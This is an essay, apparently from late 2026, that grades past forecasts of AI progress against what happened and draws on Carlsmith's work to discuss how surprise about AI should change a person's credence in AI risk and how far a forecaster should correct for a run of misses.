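| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI outperforms radiologists by about 2021 | Missed | Too fast |
| 352 AI researchers, 2016 | Dates for 32 milestones | By 2023, six early and six late | About right |
| Metaculus forecasters, from 2019 | 111 questions on AI progress | Benchmarks rose faster than expected, other measures more slowly | Mixed |
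| Superforecasters, 2021 | 57% on MMLU and 13% on MATH by June 2022 | 68% and 50% | Too slow |
| 738 AI researchers, 2022 | Dates for the same 32 milestones | By 2023, nine early and none late | Too slow |
| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | Mathematics olympiad gold in 2035 and 2030 | 2025 | Too slow |
| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | A problem of Millennium Prize class in about 2054 | 2026 | Too slow |
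| AI Digest readers, about the end of 2024 | Scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025 | Two almost exact, two too low, one too high | About right |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A detailed scenario | 65%, later 75%, of the predicted pace | Too fast |
| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by September | Too slow |
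| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May | Too slow |

Counting the rows wouldn't settle anything. Three more of Musk's dates for driverless cars, or three more mathematics benchmarks, would change the total.

### Exam questions and training budgets

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from contests for the best high school mathematicians. The best models initially scored 44% on MMLU and about 7% on MATH. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in 2023 that the superforecasters thought a MATH score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50% by then. Steinhardt's own forecast was even lower than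 theirs.

He learned from that bad miss within a year, and his next forecast was much better. In mid-2022 he gave probability distributions for July 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. The actual scores fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. A perfectly placed forecast would have had both at the 50th.

In the same year, specialists and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to persuade each other about catastrophe. The median superforecaster there expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The headline of *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025)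 continued, "They were all wrong," though the median expert was off by about five years, half as much as the median superforecaster.

Their forecasts of spending were stranger. Both groups thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows that the error lay in the expected growth of spending, which the superforecasters put at 6% to 11% a year and Epoch AI put at 34% to 91%. Over eight years, spending grows 2.3-fold at 11% a year, 10-fold at 34%, and nearly 180-fold at 91%.

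A reader of Cotra and Piper's post noticed that the experts had started with much higher cost forecasts and lowered them after discussion, which made the forecasts less accurate. Another reader, who had talked with superforecasters on other occasions, suspected that they defer to each other too much.

Forecasters also missed by a wide margin in a December 2024 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. A mathematics institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

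It is debatable how much of the Riemann proof to credit to AI, since Levent Alpöge worked on it with Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But the human contribution would have to be very large to explain a 28-year gap.

Researchers on the LEAP panel were more hopeful in 2025, though they disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

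### Todd's two mistakes

Benjamin Todd wrote an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing the AI companies' hype. In October 2026 he went back to check, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and concluded that he had been too cautious. About three of the numbers in the article were on track and three or four were too slow. His formal forecasts, which he made after joining LEAP in August 2025, turned out like this:

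| Question | Todd's forecast | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025, so still possible |
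| Yearly revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |

He counted three of the five as within the range he had given and two as misses that predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but AI still got close to his 2030 figure more than three years early.

In Todd's ranking of the groups, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most over the 18 months. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen.

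He had also given only a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium-class problem by December 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. One miss at 7% doesn't show much, since a good forecaster should see about one in fourteen such events happen. But he had other misses in the same direction.

Todd traced his errors to two mistakes. The first was betting on a return to the older trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast about halfway between the two trends. The faster one continued. Forecasting in between makes sense if an unusually good year was partly luck, as when a pupil gets their best ever mark and probably won't repeat it, but it fails if something has permanently changed, as it probably had when companies learned to train reasoning models.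 He also thought he should have given more weight to a further acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra made almost the same bet in January 2026. Her median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The older doubling time implied 16 hours, and the doubling time since 2024 implied 43. The midpoint between them, measured in doublings, is 26 hours.

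In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, which did not exceed her forecast. Within weeks she nevertheless decided that she had been much too conservative, because the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours. Her revised guess of over 100 hours by the end of the year may be slightly too high, since doubling every 105 days from September would give only about 80.

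The LEAP panel predicted even slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When it began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

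An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about 216 days, and the superforecasters' figure implies about 209. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was 207. The typical forecast therefore implied, perhaps unintentionally, that two years of faster progress had ended that week.

The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so their forecast implies that after 2026 the horizon would take more than two years to double. I can't think of a trend that would justify this. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is roughly estimated at 7 to 10 hours, so it may already have reached eight.

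Todd's second mistake was to think in percentage points when progress was steady on a logarithmic scale. He wrote that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, but that he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Suppose a score goes from 5% to 10% in a year. A forecaster who adds five points a year expects 25% three years later, while one who keeps doubling expects 80%. The forecasts differ by only five points after the first year, so the first forecaster gets little early warning of the error.

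A score above 50% can't double, so in that range it is better to track the number of right answers for each wrong one. An AI that scores 80% has four right answers for each wrong one, and doubling that to eight raises its score to 89%. By this measure, FrontierMath's rise from 2% to 40% was five doublings, and its rise from 40% to 94% was about four and a half. The second rise was therefore slightly smaller, though it looks larger on an ordinary graph.

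Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

### The survey that looked right

The first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, is the best evidence that forecasters don't generally underestimate AI progress. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded its forecasts for 32 milestones in 2023 and called the result "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than the surveyed researchers' median date and six later. The researchers had even predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023.

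The average doesn't show that researchers underestimated progress on some kinds of task and overestimated it on others. All six milestones reached earlier than predicted involved language, code or images, while the late ones included three video games and folding laundry. Cotra and Piper saw the same pattern.

The survey also looked accurate partly because it was graded in 2023. In 2016 the researchers had expected AI to prove a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and that forecast was still pending when the survey was graded. The Riemann hypothesis certainly qualifies as such a theorem, so that forecast was 40 years too slow.

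In summer 2022, AI Impacts asked mostly different people the same questions again. By Alexander's 2023 count, nine milestones had come early and none on time or late. Some had come before the survey. An AI had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed expected this in 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

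The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. If those probabilities had been accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have arrived that early. Eight is too many to explain by luck alone, although ChatGPT accounted for five of the nine at once, so those five weren't separate surprises.

Alexander thinks similar experts did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 because many of them had no detailed view and gave a number that sounded reasonable. If a hard but possible task sounds about six years away whenever you ask, people will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If it then happens in 2023, the first group will be off by one year and the second by five, though they reasoned the same way. The typical forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, about half the six-year shift expected under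 this explanation if nobody had learned anything.

The surveys' answers about human-level AI support him. In 2016 the researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but every occupation only by 2138, although the two questions are nearly the same. In the 2023 survey, by Korzekwa and others, the dates were 2047 and 2116. Anyone can therefore make researchers seem to expect human-level AI soon or much later by choosing which date to quote.

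### Forecasters who expected too much

Many early predictions about AI were confident and wrong. Those of Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, were decades too optimistic. According to Rose Hadshar, one team in the 2022 tournament cited about 75 years of optimistic predictions as a reason to expect slow progress. That was a reasonable inference from the history, but it predicted the next four years poorly.

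*AI 2027* is the most detailed recent forecast to have overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. By July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%, or 16 months. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

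Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. When long delays are more plausible than equally large early arrivals, a scenario based on the most likely year will usually run ahead of events. Being slightly too fast is therefore a mild error for this scenario. By November 2026, Croxton had reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that experts had again moved their dates for superintelligence earlier.

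Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% also depends on how they averaged. They grouped similar predictions into categories before averaging, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. They thought the lower figure was the better guide, but critics and admirers could each have chosen a different figure from the same data.

### How to get the answer you want

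AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By early September 2026 it had resolved five of them, and only one had come true, that AI would win an olympiad gold medal. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. This record suggests that AI is badly overhyped, although Todd's record, published seven weeks later, suggests that almost everybody underestimated it.

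The two lists are compatible. People get attention by promising something extraordinary soon, so a list of well-publicized predictions mostly contains ones that can be wrong only by expecting progress too early. "AI won't solve a great mathematical problem until 2054" is a much worse prediction than "AI will write 90% of code by 2025", but it attracts no attention. Todd's list, meanwhile, relies heavily on benchmarks, where AI has improved most.

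The scoring rules also differ. A company deadline met six months late counts as a miss in the ledger, but Todd would call the same forecast a little optimistic.

Whether forecasters seem to have underestimated progress also depends on which forecasters you ask. The AI Digest, which explains AI progress to the public, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media to forecast 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every human task by 2030. Epoch AI reported that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Many months after they made that forecast, Todd, who was bolder than most of the LEAP panel, predicted 32% for a date a year later than theirs. Someone who looked only at the AI Digest survey would conclude that forecasters had not underestimated progress on FrontierMath.

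People who expect AGI early aren't necessarily the best forecasters. In the AI Digest group, those who expected AGI after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

A less obvious bias comes from when the forecasts are checked. Suppose a well-informed forecaster expects ten events in 2030, each equally likely to come earlier or later. By 2026, two may have happened. A journalist who collects forecasts of events that came sooner than predicted will find those two. The other eight are still pending, and nobody can yet show that any of their dates was too early. Collecting only forecasts whose dates have passed without the event happening gives the opposite bias.

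*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts put even odds on human-level AI by 2040 to 2050. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert still gave 2050 as the date for AGI, assuming it happens this century, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. The definitions differ, but for the next twenty years events can only show that these forecasts were too slow.

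A survey's summary can misstate the question that forecasters answered. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but a reader objected that the survey hadn't asked this. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) instead describes the answer as the share of panel members who would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. These are different forecasts, since someone who expects 23% of a jury to vote to convict may be almost certain of an acquittal. Anyone using the wrong version to score the experts would be judging a forecast the experts never made.

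The remedy is to set the questions, forecasters and scoring rule before anyone knows the outcomes, and then report the results for every question. LEAP and the tournaments do this fairly well, but their organisers still choose what to ask, and they tend to choose benchmarks that are hard today and that AI companies are trying to beat. A good record on benchmark forecasts doesn't show how well people would forecast on questions that nobody thought to ask.

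### Which questions did they get wrong?

Even allowing for these objections, forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks and in mathematics. The pattern appears in contests with questions set in advance, among several kinds of forecaster, and in most years since 2021. It also appears in a Metaculus tournament that the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving commissioned in 2019. Across the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, forecasters showed no overall bias, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Some of the questions that weren't about benchmarks were poor measures of AI, such as one about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly do other work.

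The AI Digest survey is the main exception, though only a partial one. Its respondents predicted that the best AI would score 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and it scored 82%. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, which tests ordinary computer use, and the result was 72.6%. They overestimated progress only on SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%. These errors are small compared with those of 2021, and respondents could largely have avoided them by extrapolating the recent trend.

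Forecasters underestimated revenue even more consistently. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have produced only $19 billion. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Only Todd's forecast of $225 billion looks too high. Revenue is useful evidence because no AI company can raise it by training on the test, though it doesn't show whether the products were worth what customers paid.

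Forecasters have tended to overestimate progress in robots and vehicles. *AGI Has Been Delayed*, by Rodney Brooks, collects promises Elon Musk made up to 2019. Musk said that Teslas would drive themselves and cross the United States alone by 2017, that their owners would be able to sleep in them by about 2019, and that a million would be on the road by 2020 with hardware that needed no human attention. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. By 2019 he said they would spread over 30 to 50 years.

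Brooks attributed the delay to rare, strange situations, which can make a car unfit to drive alone even if it copes with a motorway every day. He also argued that AGI must be even further off than driverless cars, because it would be able to drive. This reasoning may be right about AI that can do everything a person can, but it would have been a very poor way to predict when AI would do advanced mathematics. A reader pointed out that Urmson had also expected small deployments within five years, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities.

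Jobs have changed less than the boldest forecasters predicted. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists still have jobs, which involve more than reading scans, so an AI could match them on a benchmark without replacing them.

Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd, who expected the same, says there hasn't been one. AI use at work has grown slightly faster than they expected. Most of the LEAP panel expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18% of working hours.

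Forecasts about danger and public reaction are too few to show a pattern. AI Digest's respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many of them had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, and only about 0.6% did.

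## What should repeated surprise do to a person's beliefs?

A forecaster who has underestimated progress on AI benchmarks for several years in a row has reason to expect faster progress next time, though it is hard to know how much faster. It is also hard to say how these surprises should affect the forecaster's level of concern. Someone who gets more frightened with every new AI model may be learning from the evidence, or may have ignored it until each model arrived.

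The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* discusses the many people who start to worry about AI after trying a new model such as GPT-4. That change makes sense if the model is better than they expected, or if they also learn something else, such as that experts are worried. But people who expected a model that good have no new reason to worry when it comes out.

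### Today's credence is an average

Carlsmith's argument depends on the rule of probability that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. You can follow this rule and still predict which way your mind will probably change, though people sometimes think otherwise. Suppose you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that your credence will rise to 100% and a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. A rise is almost certain, but it would be much smaller than the fall, so the average is still 99%.

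His main example uses GPT-6, which didn't exist yet. Suppose you think it is 80% likely to be "scary smart", whatever that means to you. If it is, you will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Doom here means an existential catastrophe caused by AI with goals that its makers didn't intend. Your credence in doom today should then be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Many people in this position would say something like 10%, because the model is years away and does not feel frightening. Others might do the calculation but guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, which gives 18% overall. If they then see the model and jump to 50%, they were wrong about how they would react.

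Carlsmith uses a bet to show why this is a mistake. A ticket pays $100 if doom happens, assuming somebody could collect. You agree today to sell the ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, because you expect to value it at $20 by then. GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, and you now value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

GPT-6 Astra is now out, so people can compare their reactions with the example. Other evidence aside, anyone who held those credences should have gone from 42% to 50% if they found the model scary smart, and dropped to 10% if they didn't. Finding it scary smart adds only eight points because the 42% already accounted for most of that alarm.

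### How much more worried can you expect to become?

The averaging rule also limits the chance you can assign to a large rise in your worry. Suppose your credence today is *p*, and you assign a chance *q* to its some day being at least *x* times as high. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be at least *q* × *x* × *p*. The average has to equal *p*, so *q* can't be more than 1/*x*. The chance you assign to your credence doubling therefore can't be more than 50%, and the chance you assign to its growing tenfold can't be more than 10%. This holds even if your credence later falls back, because you can take the average at the moment when it first gets that high.

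The limit is very strict for people who start with tiny credences. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the chance of doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million. He later called even that too generous, and he doubts that such estimates are a good method. Someone who held that credence should give at most a one in 50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. If they also thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be as impressive as it is, its arrival could at most double their credence, to 0.00004%. The same limit applies to pessimists. A person who is 99.99% sure of doom should give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

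In the Future of Life Institute's June 2023 podcast *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, Carlsmith imagined a GPT-7 that could solve Millennium Prize problems, and asked how likely sceptics thought that was. A sceptic who gave it one chance in 1,000, and who would put the probability of doom at 1% if it happened, already had to put doom at one in 100,000 or more. AI solved such problems in 2026, before any GPT-7 appeared. Anyone who shared Todd's 7% estimate for this, and who would have moved to 20% on doom if it happened, should have put doom at 1.4% or more beforehand.

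Carlsmith had made this kind of mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of people building advanced AI agents by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives a chance of doom of just under 8% if such agents are built. He was predicting that, when he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that things would turn out fine. He soon realised that he would be more scared than that. If he expected to put the chance of doom at 20% once such machines existed, his estimate for 2070 should have been at least 13%.

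He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon afterwards, although in 2021 he should have thought such a change less than 50% likely. He allows that new evidence might have justified it, but thinks he may just have been wrong, in which case he should say "oops" and move on. He gives the same advice to anyone who starts with a credence like Thorstad's, sees something alarming, and now thinks 20% is about right. Even though that is a millionfold increase, they shouldn't stay near the old number just to look consistent.

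### "I will worry when I see it"

People who say this usually mean that they aren't worried now. Whether that is coherent depends on how likely they think they are to see it. Multiplying that chance by the credence they would then hold gives the lowest credence in doom that they can hold today:

| Chance of seeing it | If it would take you to 1% | If it would take you to 10% | If it would take you to 50% |
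|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 9% | 45% |

One possible threshold for autonomy is an agent that pays its own computing bills for three months. Someone who thinks such an agent is 60% likely by 2029, and who would put the chance of doom at 10% if they saw one, should already put it at 6% or more. Seeing the agent would then raise their estimate by at most four percentage points.

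Some people are waiting for academics to endorse concern about AI, rather than for AI to reach a particular capability. If they would put the risk from advanced AI above 1% after a paper in *Nature* endorsed the concern, and they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper in the next decade, they should already put the risk above 0.1%. Others said before 2023 that they would worry once the experts did. Carlsmith asks whether it was really so hard to imagine that many experts would start to worry.

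The argument assumes that you trust your later judgement. A person with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate today because of that. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self about AI, because he will have seen much more of it by then. He thinks he should trust his later self equally if it turns out to be less scared.

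The argument also applies only to beliefs. Someone at 6% may sensibly put off an expensive precaution until they reach 10%, if there will still be time to take it, but they can't say that they have no worry yet.

Carlsmith blames much of the problem on the difference between knowing something in the abstract and feeling that it is real. In April 2023 he saw a paper about 25 AI agents that lived in a simulated world like the game *The Sims* and held a Valentine's Day party. It made him feel that he was more likely to be living in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such agents were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. To avoid being surprised in the same way by AI risk, he tries to picture future systems in enough detail to frighten himself in advance.

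### When growing worry makes sense

Evidence usually moves people towards the truth, so someone who thinks doom unlikely should normally expect to become less worried. Carlsmith compares this person to a scientist who doesn't believe in God. God could appear to her in a tower of flames at any moment, and each moment this doesn't happen should make her very slightly surer of her atheism. So a sceptic about AI risk who privately expects to grow more worried should ask why they expect that.

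Two examples from Katja Grace show that there can be a good answer. In the first, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, and you will then put your chance of dying at 10%. So you can predict that you will probably become more worried about dying, even though you probably won't die.

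In the second, you plan to drive somewhere at three o'clock, but there is a 10% chance the trip will fall through. As three o'clock approaches and the trip is still on, your chance of having an accident that day rises. It then falls during the drive as the time left on the road shrinks.

Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2070, and a 5% chance of doom if it does, puts the overall chance of doom at 3%. That estimate should rise towards 5% as AGI looks more certain, but AGI's arrival can't explain a rise to 50%. Either they have learned something unexpected about how dangerous AGI is, or they never really believed the 5%.

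The waterfall example also assumes that you can't hear how big the waterfall is from a mile away. With AI there are some early clues, including whether current agents break rules and whether researchers can find out why. Carlsmith overheard a worried person say that they would accept empirical arguments for being concerned, but only theoretical arguments for being reassured. He rejects this because anyone who would become more worried after seeing a bad sign should become less worried when it doesn't appear.

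The reduction may be small, though. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, someone starts with a 50% chance that each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% risk of a Russian nuclear strike, and a 50% chance that it carries none. After three new types and no strike, they should still give the 2% theory a 48.5% chance.

Carlsmith warns against relying too heavily on this reasoning when probabilities are very small. Suppose someone asks for your probability that the next president will be a potato. You say one in 10^50, then reconsider and say one in 10^40. The second number is ten billion times the first, so by the 1/*x* rule you should have thought the change practically impossible. But you made up both numbers, and you received no astonishing evidence in between.

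He thinks the probability of AI doom is more worth arguing about than that, but people's estimates of it are also unstable. Some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom seems suspiciously specific. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they are thinking about. Some apparent reactions to a new model may be variation of this kind.

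### Eight misses or one and a half?

The averaging rule applies to forecasts of progress too. A forecaster who expects the next result to beat their forecast should raise the forecast until they no longer expect that. How far to raise it depends on how much evidence the past misses provide, which is usually less than one would guess from counting them.

Several AI forecasts can be wrong because of one shared cause, as happened when ChatGPT came out. Similarly, a person who checks a slow watch eight times gets the time wrong eight times because of a single fault.

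Statisticians measure how closely misses move together with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 for unrelated misses and 1 for misses that are always identical. If *n* misses each have the same correlation with all the others, they carry as much weight as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Eight misses with a correlation of 0.6 count as 8 / 5.2, or about one and a half, independent misses. The formula comes from comparing averages. Averaging many misses cancels most of their independent luck but none of the luck they all share, so even a thousand misses correlated at 0.6 would count as only about 1.7 independent ones.

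A run of misses in the same direction is much less suspicious if the forecaster's errors are correlated. An unbiased forecaster with independent errors would have only a 0.4% chance of underestimating the pace of progress in eight forecasts out of eight. If the errors followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the chance would be about 15%.

A forecaster can get more evidence by looking for misses that are unlikely to share a cause. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low, which is some evidence of a wider problem. But forecasters expected too much of driverless cars, so it would be a mistake to bring every predicted AI date forward by the same amount.

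### Correcting too much

Suppose eight milestones arrived a year earlier than you forecast, on average. Moving all your forecasts a full year earlier would probably be too much, because some of the average miss was luck. Assume luck typically moves a single milestone by about a year, and that you originally thought a lasting bias of about a year in either direction was plausible. The best correction is then about 10.7 months if the misses are independent, and about 7.3 months if they are correlated at 0.6.

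The right correction also depends on whether the cause of the surprise is still operating. Suppose you forecast a time horizon six months ahead, and the result is one doubling above your forecast. If this came from a one-off improvement, your forecast for a year from now should rise by one doubling, to twice the old figure. If progress has permanently sped up by one extra doubling every six months, the forecast should rise by three doublings, to eight times the old figure. One surprise isn't enough to tell which has happened. Todd's misses came partly from assuming that a speed-up would fade, but someone who assumes that every speed-up will last could overestimate progress just as badly.

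Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Early in 2025, he saw reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps fast enough to reach a time horizon of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that progress had been only about 50% faster than its historical rate. He then expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* he revised his forecast to a good deal faster.

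In that later post he decided that AI was further along than he had thought, that it was more useful at a given level of ability, and that it would therefore speed up its own development more this year. One piece of evidence can justify all three changes if together they account for the surprise. A forecaster who makes each change large enough to explain the whole surprise counts the same evidence three times.

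### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, made the most striking correction of 2026. It had already revised its dates in both directions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the modellers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A member of the group told a reader that he was eager to compare real data on this speed-up with the model's predictions.

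At first the data favoured the later dates. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February, measured progress was behind its predictions. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI's help with research was only 17% of the predicted level.

Then time horizons grew faster than the group expected. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates only slightly and reported that the group felt "somewhat more confident" because its methods and evidence had improved.

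In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the boldest version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

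They responded with much earlier dates. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

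They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The existing model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much each extra point on a capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
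| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The dates are fairly close together, but most of the methods use the same few facts about Anthropic, so, like the eight misses, they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The earliest date is also based only on the simulations that had predicted such a large speed-up, which were fewer than 4% of the total. When the group also required those simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

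A 4% outcome can be bad luck. Among twenty independent outcomes that each have a 4% chance, there is a 56% chance that at least one happens. But luck is a less convincing explanation here, because AI's speed-up of research is central to the model and the group had singled it out before the data came in as something to check.

The group considered whether it had given the model the wrong numbers or built it wrong. One leading possible explanation concerned the near-full automation of coding by AI. The group called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

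According to the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled coding speed. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of about four times. Measured in doublings, his estimate was roughly halfway between the two. If the staff were closer to the truth, Kokotajlo made much the same error as Todd, who had forecast between two trends.

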